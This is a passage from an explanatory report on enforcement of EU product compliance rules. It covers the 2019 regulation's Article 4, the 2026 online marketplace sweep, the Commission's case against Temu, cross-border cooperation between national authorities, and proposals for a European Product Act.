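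Import declarations do not include the operator's name, so customs officers have to open a parcel to look for it and cannot use it to select risky parcels in advance. The Commission concluded that this "basically prevents any effective enforcement" at the external border. It had already proposed in 2023 adding the operator's details to the data that customs receives.

Article 4 added little cost. The cost of market surveillance had not changed for 65% of authorities, while about 10% reported a slight increase and 3% a significant one. The few manufacturers that gave an estimate put the cost of Article 4 at around 1% to 1.5% of their total cost of complying with EU rules. According to Deloitte, that may be too high because some businesses were unsure what Article 4 required.

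### The 2026 product safety sweep

More recent figures come from a product safety sweep, a check that national authorities carry out simultaneously under the 2023 regulation. They examined nearly 1,700 offers on 35 online marketplaces from May to July 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that the Commission and the authorities announced the results on 7 September. The listings were for childcare and gym products, and only 58% included the manufacturer's details, the responsible person in the EU and the product's identification. Authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about non-compliant listings.

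The marketplaces did better on their own duties. In 2026, 91% had registered in the Safety Gate Portal and named a contact point for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. All had a contact point for consumers, up from 64%. The first sweep, described in the European Commission's *Resumen informe UE SWEEP 2025*, covered only childcare articles, so some of the change may reflect a different selection of marketplaces.

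The authorities checked listings against the information requirements of the 2023 regulation, so the results do not measure compliance with Article 4 itself. They also do not show whether the goods were safe. A pram may be unsafe whether or not its listing names a responsible person.

### The Temu fine

The largest penalty in this area so far came under the Digital Services Act, not the 2019 regulation. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million for not properly assessing the risk of illegal products spreading on its platform (EUbusiness, *EU accepts Temu plan on illegal products following €200m fine*, 2026). To act under the 2019 regulation, a national authority would have had to show a breach of that regulation or of a product law, and identify an economic operator to hold responsible. The Commission did not have to do either, because the Digital Services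 Act's duty to assess risks applies to the platform as a whole.

In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's action plan. Temu agreed to analyse the risks specific to its platform, measure whether its countermeasures work and assess the limits of its content moderation. It will also examine whether its recommendations amplify illegal goods and how sellers exploit its features to spread them. An interim risk assessment, due within four months, must cover the six months to 30 November 2026.

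The plan did not end the case, and on 17 November the Commission announced its preliminary view that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu requires sellers to submit test reports for very few of their products and often does not check those reports (The Brussels Times, *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products*, 2026). It has classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its global annual turnover (Euronews, *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe*, 2026).

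## How well does enforcement work, and how does the EU plan to change it?

The Commission could act against Temu directly, but the European Parliament and Council left enforcement of the 2019 regulation to the Member States. Authorities in 27 countries therefore police a single market. A dangerous charger may have its importer in one country, its warehouse in a second and its buyers in all 27.

### How national authorities work together

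If the Spanish authority formally decides that a charger breaks the rules, authorities elsewhere presume under Article 11(9) that it is non-compliant, which can save them a second laboratory test. But to get the charger off Finnish shelves, the Finnish authority still has to learn of the decision, recognise the charger (perhaps under another brand name) and take its own measures.

ICSMS, the shared database, is supposed to make this easier. Authorities must record their in-depth checks there, including test reports, the measures they took and any corrective action by the business. Unlike Safety Gate, ICSMS also covers lesser faults, such as missing documents.

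If the charger's importer keeps its sales records in Rotterdam, Spanish inspectors cannot search the office there. Once they have made every appropriate effort to get the records themselves, Article 22 lets them send a reasoned request to the Dutch authority, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. The Dutch authority may refuse if the Spanish authority has not shown that it needs the information to establish a breach, or if answering would substantially impair the Dutch authority's own work.

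Under Article 23, the Spanish authority can also ask the Dutch one to act, for example by stopping the importer's sales. The Dutch authority must do so without delay, but the article sets no fixed deadline. It may refuse if the request contains too little information, if it considers the request contrary to EU product law, or if complying would substantially impair its own work. Article 24 requires authorities to send both kinds of request through ICSMS on standard forms.

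The exception for an authority's own work seems reasonable, since a small office could otherwise spend all its time on other countries' cases. But if a state underfunds its authority, the exception also gives that authority a lawful reason to refuse other countries' requests.

The EU created the Network to make national practice more consistent. Its members are representatives of the Member States, the chairs of the sector groups and the Commission. The Network can propose common priorities and joint campaigns, but its decisions are only recommendations, so a state that disagrees can ignore them. Peer reviews, in which authorities assess one another's work, are voluntary too.

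### What the figures show

The main enforcement figures are counts of parcels, checks, or faults among products that inspectors had reason to examine. None of them measures the share of all products on the EU market that break the rules. Ashton brings together most of these figures from Commission documents, and Tanti (2026), in *Online shopping shake-up*, reports the results for cosmetics and protective equipment.

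| What the figure counts | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels worth up to €150 entering the EU | 1.4 billion in 2022, 2.4 billion in 2023, 4.6 billion in 2024, 5.8 billion in 2025 | All such imports. The 2025 figure is informal, and the Commission has also given 2.3 billion for 2023. |
| Customs checks on product compliance | 203 per million imports in 2022, 124 in 2023, 82 in 2024 | How often officers checked, not what they found |
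| Checks by market surveillance authorities | 82 products per million inhabitants in 2023, 102 in 2024 | How often authorities checked, not what they found |
| Safety Gate alerts | 4,671 in 2025, up 13% on 2024 | Only dangers that authorities found and reported |
| Toys and small electronic devices on four major marketplaces, April to June 2025 | 55% non-compliant; 84% dangerous in laboratory tests | Targeted checks on high-risk imports |
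| Cosmetics and personal protective equipment bought online from sellers outside the EU, 2025 | 65% of cosmetics and 60% of protective equipment non-compliant | Coordinated checks, not a sample of the whole market |

The 84% probably covers only the products that went to a laboratory, which would explain why it is higher than the 55% even though every dangerous toy is also non-compliant. If officers examine 100 toys and send the 25 most suspicious for testing, 21 of those may prove dangerous while 55 of the 100 have a fault of some kind. Neither Ashton nor Tanti gives the number of products behind these percentages.

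Smaller national exercises are just as selective. Hungarian authorities tested 20 suspect products and all 20 failed, according to Capital's *Temu, Shein, AliExpress și Amazon, vizate de controale*.

Safety Gate alerts have more than doubled since 2022. The rise could come from more dangerous goods, more inspections or better reporting, and the total number of alerts does not show how much each contributed. Cosmetics accounted for the largest share of alerts in 2025 (36%), followed by toys (16%) and electrical appliances (11%).

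### Why non-compliant products get through

The growth in parcels explains much of the weakness at the border. Between 2022 and 2024 the rate of customs checks fell by 60% while the number of parcels more than tripled, so officers probably carried out somewhat more checks in 2024 than in 2022. Extra checks alone would be an expensive remedy, because matching the 2022 rate in 2024 would have taken about two and a half times as many checks and still covered only 1 import in 5,000.

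But parcels from abroad can be only part of the explanation. Ashton attributes 1,648 of the 2025 alerts, or about 35%, to products from within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Products from China accounted for 2,006, or 43%.

Authorities also struggle to enforce the rules against many of the foreign sellers, as the 14% compliance rate in the 2023 exercise on Article 4 suggests. This is probably the best explanation for weak enforcement against direct online sales, but it matters much less for goods that an EU company makes or imports.

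A shortage of resources is plausible but harder to test. At the 2024 rate, a country of 10 million people would check about 1,000 products a year. The Commission called market surveillance "insufficient" in its 2026 report on the single market, and in July 2025 Parliament asked for more money for the authorities. But Ashton's briefing gives no figures on staff or budgets, and without them it is impossible to tell whether countries that spend more also catch more non-compliant products. The number of products checked per inhabitant rose by about a quarter in a year, so some authorities have evidently found ways to check more.

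The evidence that enforcement differs between countries is better. According to Recital 33 of the regulation, surveillance is more rigorous in some Member States than in others, and seven years later the Commission still found "uneven national control performance". It also described cooperation between customs and market surveillance authorities as inefficient. Maximum fines differ too, even within Austria. None of this evidence shows how often importers deliberately choose the country that checks least.

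The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted its own evaluation of the regulation in April 2026. Ashton reports that the committee concluded the problems lie in enforcement, not the rules. It recommended minimum quality criteria for authorised representatives and a public database of these representatives. It also found significant confusion between the regulation and the laws on product safety, customs and consumer protection.

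The Commission must publish its own evaluation by 31 December 2026 but does not appear to have done so as of early December. It had planned to propose new rules in the third quarter and evaluate the existing ones in the fourth. Ashton describes the review as "an immediate response driven by political considerations".

### The European Product Act

The EU plans to reform both the New Legislative Framework and the 2019 regulation through the European Product Act. Journalists saw a draft in September 2026, and Kroet's *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (2026) gave the release date as 6 October. On 7 October the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which it expects to help cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026)). By 19 October, however, it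 had postponed presenting the European Product Act, according to Capital. It does not appear to have published the proposal since, so the provisions described here come from press reports of a draft and may change.

The main elements of the import overhaul described in Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) are liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. According to Tanti, an economic operator in the EU would be legally responsible when an imported product breaks the rules. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, that operator would have to be an importer or an authorised representative. Tanti does not mention fulfilment service providers, which can fill the role today under Article 4.

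Marketplaces would have to verify that a product has either a digital product passport, an electronic record of its identity and compliance, or another record that identifies the manufacturer. Passports first become compulsory on 18 February 2027, and only for certain batteries, so the other record would matter more for most goods at first. A dishonest trader could falsify a passport, just as it can misuse the CE marking, but an electronic record could still help customs officers, who now have to open a parcel to look for the name of the Article 4 operator. Kroet reports that the draft would give customs new digital tools to identify non-compliant imports.

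A marketplace notified of an illegal product would have to remove it and stop it from reappearing. In the 2025 product safety sweep, authorities found six cases in which a product reappeared after a very large platform had removed it. A marketplace that failed in these duties could, in certain circumstances, become legally responsible for the product.

Importers would pay the new fee, which would depend on the estimated cost of market surveillance. The European Commission's *Comprehensive EU toolbox for safe and sustainable e-commerce* (2025) had already raised the idea of a fee on goods delivered directly to consumers. Press accounts of the draft give no amount. At the 2025 volume, every 10 cents per parcel would bring in about €580 million a year.

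The fee would be lower for goods imported in bulk than for single parcels. If this persuaded sellers to ship in bulk, it could help enforcement even if the fee raised little money. An authority can judge a container of 10,000 identical chargers from a few samples, whereas the same number of parcels from hundreds of sellers could need hundreds of separate checks. A bulk shipment also normally has an importer in the EU.

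### Should marketplaces be liable when nobody else is?

Consumer groups and manufacturers want marketplaces to take more responsibility. In their joint letter, Toy Industries of Europe and the other signatories ask the EU to treat a platform as the responsible economic operator when no other liable operator exists in the EU or European Economic Area, or when authorities cannot identify or trace one. The platform would have to show that such an operator exists. It would also count as placing a product on the market itself if it led an average consumer to believe it was the supplier.

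The Spanish authority could then turn to the marketplace about the wooden train that a Vietnamese maker posts straight to Spain. Under the reported draft, the marketplace would be liable only if it had failed in its own duties.

The main legal obstacle to making marketplaces automatically liable is the protection for hosting services, because marketplaces would be liable regardless of what they knew. A duty to stop one identified product from reappearing is narrower, but a platform might have to scan every new listing to fulfil it.

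The reform of EU customs law avoids the conflict by letting marketplaces choose whether to take on an importer's obligations, including those on product compliance. Parliament has said that this arrangement should remain consistent with the Digital Services Act. But a marketplace with many risky sellers has little reason to volunteer. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* also objects that customs law does not govern products when traders offer them for sale and does not give authorities a responsible operator to approach after import.

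A marketplace could reply that the EU should first use the laws it already has, as the Commission did against Temu. Some outside the platform business also doubt the need for more rules. Boledi (2026), writing for Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries, says that "the challenge is not a lack of rules" but how they interact and how authorities enforce them. The Economic and Social Committee found something similar, though neither it nor Boledi was defending marketplaces.

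Another objection is cost. A marketplace that had the same responsibility for products as an importer would probably check more documents, buy insurance and drop sellers it could not verify, including some small, honest ones. A very large platform could bear the cost more easily than a small European competitor because it could spread it over billions of sales.

Requiring marketplaces to confirm, before a listing goes live, that a named operator exists and accepts the role seems easier to reconcile with the hosting protections than automatic liability, because the marketplace would not have to judge whether a toy is safe. It would also address a common failure in the 2023 exercise, in which most of the businesses approached did not name an operator. It would do little about representatives who accept the role and then ignore the authorities, but the committee's quality criteria could help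 with that.

BEUC also wants fines linked to turnover, according to Capital. In a separate checklist, BEUC (2026) asks for a formal channel for consumer organisations to alert national authorities and the Commission to dangerous products in several countries. It accepts that such work cannot replace the authorities' own.

### An EU authority or stronger national ones?

Orgalim's *The European Product Act* (2026) contains ten proposals for market surveillance, including an EU authority and minimum criteria for checks, intended to increase how many are carried out. Orgalim argues that national authorities concentrate on consumer goods, so an EU authority could inspect products made for businesses. It also wants customs and market surveillance authorities to have joint guidelines and to justify any departure from them.

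More controversially, Orgalim wants to redefine a "product presenting a risk" to include economic harm from non-compliance. Authorities could then act more readily against a safe machine whose maker undercuts rivals by avoiding the cost of compliance. The change would help honest manufacturers, but unless budgets grew, it could also take inspectors away from products that injure people.

BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, also supports an EU authority. But both associations want it to have a carefully defined mandate, and neither wants it to take over all the work of national authorities, which know their local markets better. National inspectors already speak the language, know the local traders and can apply to the local courts when they need permission to enter a warehouse.

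Governments have asked for different changes. In September 2024 Germany, supported by Austria, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Poland, called for stronger powers for market surveillance authorities against platforms and closer coordination with customs. In December 2025 France went further and called for an EU-level authority. In a note for the ministers' meeting on 28 May 2026, six Member States focused on future-proof rules, extensive use of digital technology and a level playing field for companies. At the meeting the Dutch delegation added that consistent legislation could reduce the administrative burden on business.

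The European Parliament has asked the Commission to assess the need for an EU authority. It has also proposed a digital supervisory mechanism that national authorities designated by the Member States would run.

An EU authority would probably be most useful against marketplaces that show the same listing in 27 countries, where one decision could replace 27, and less useful against a local importer whose warehouse a national inspector can visit the same day. Press accounts of the draft mention stronger enforcement at EU level but do not specify whether a new authority would carry it out.
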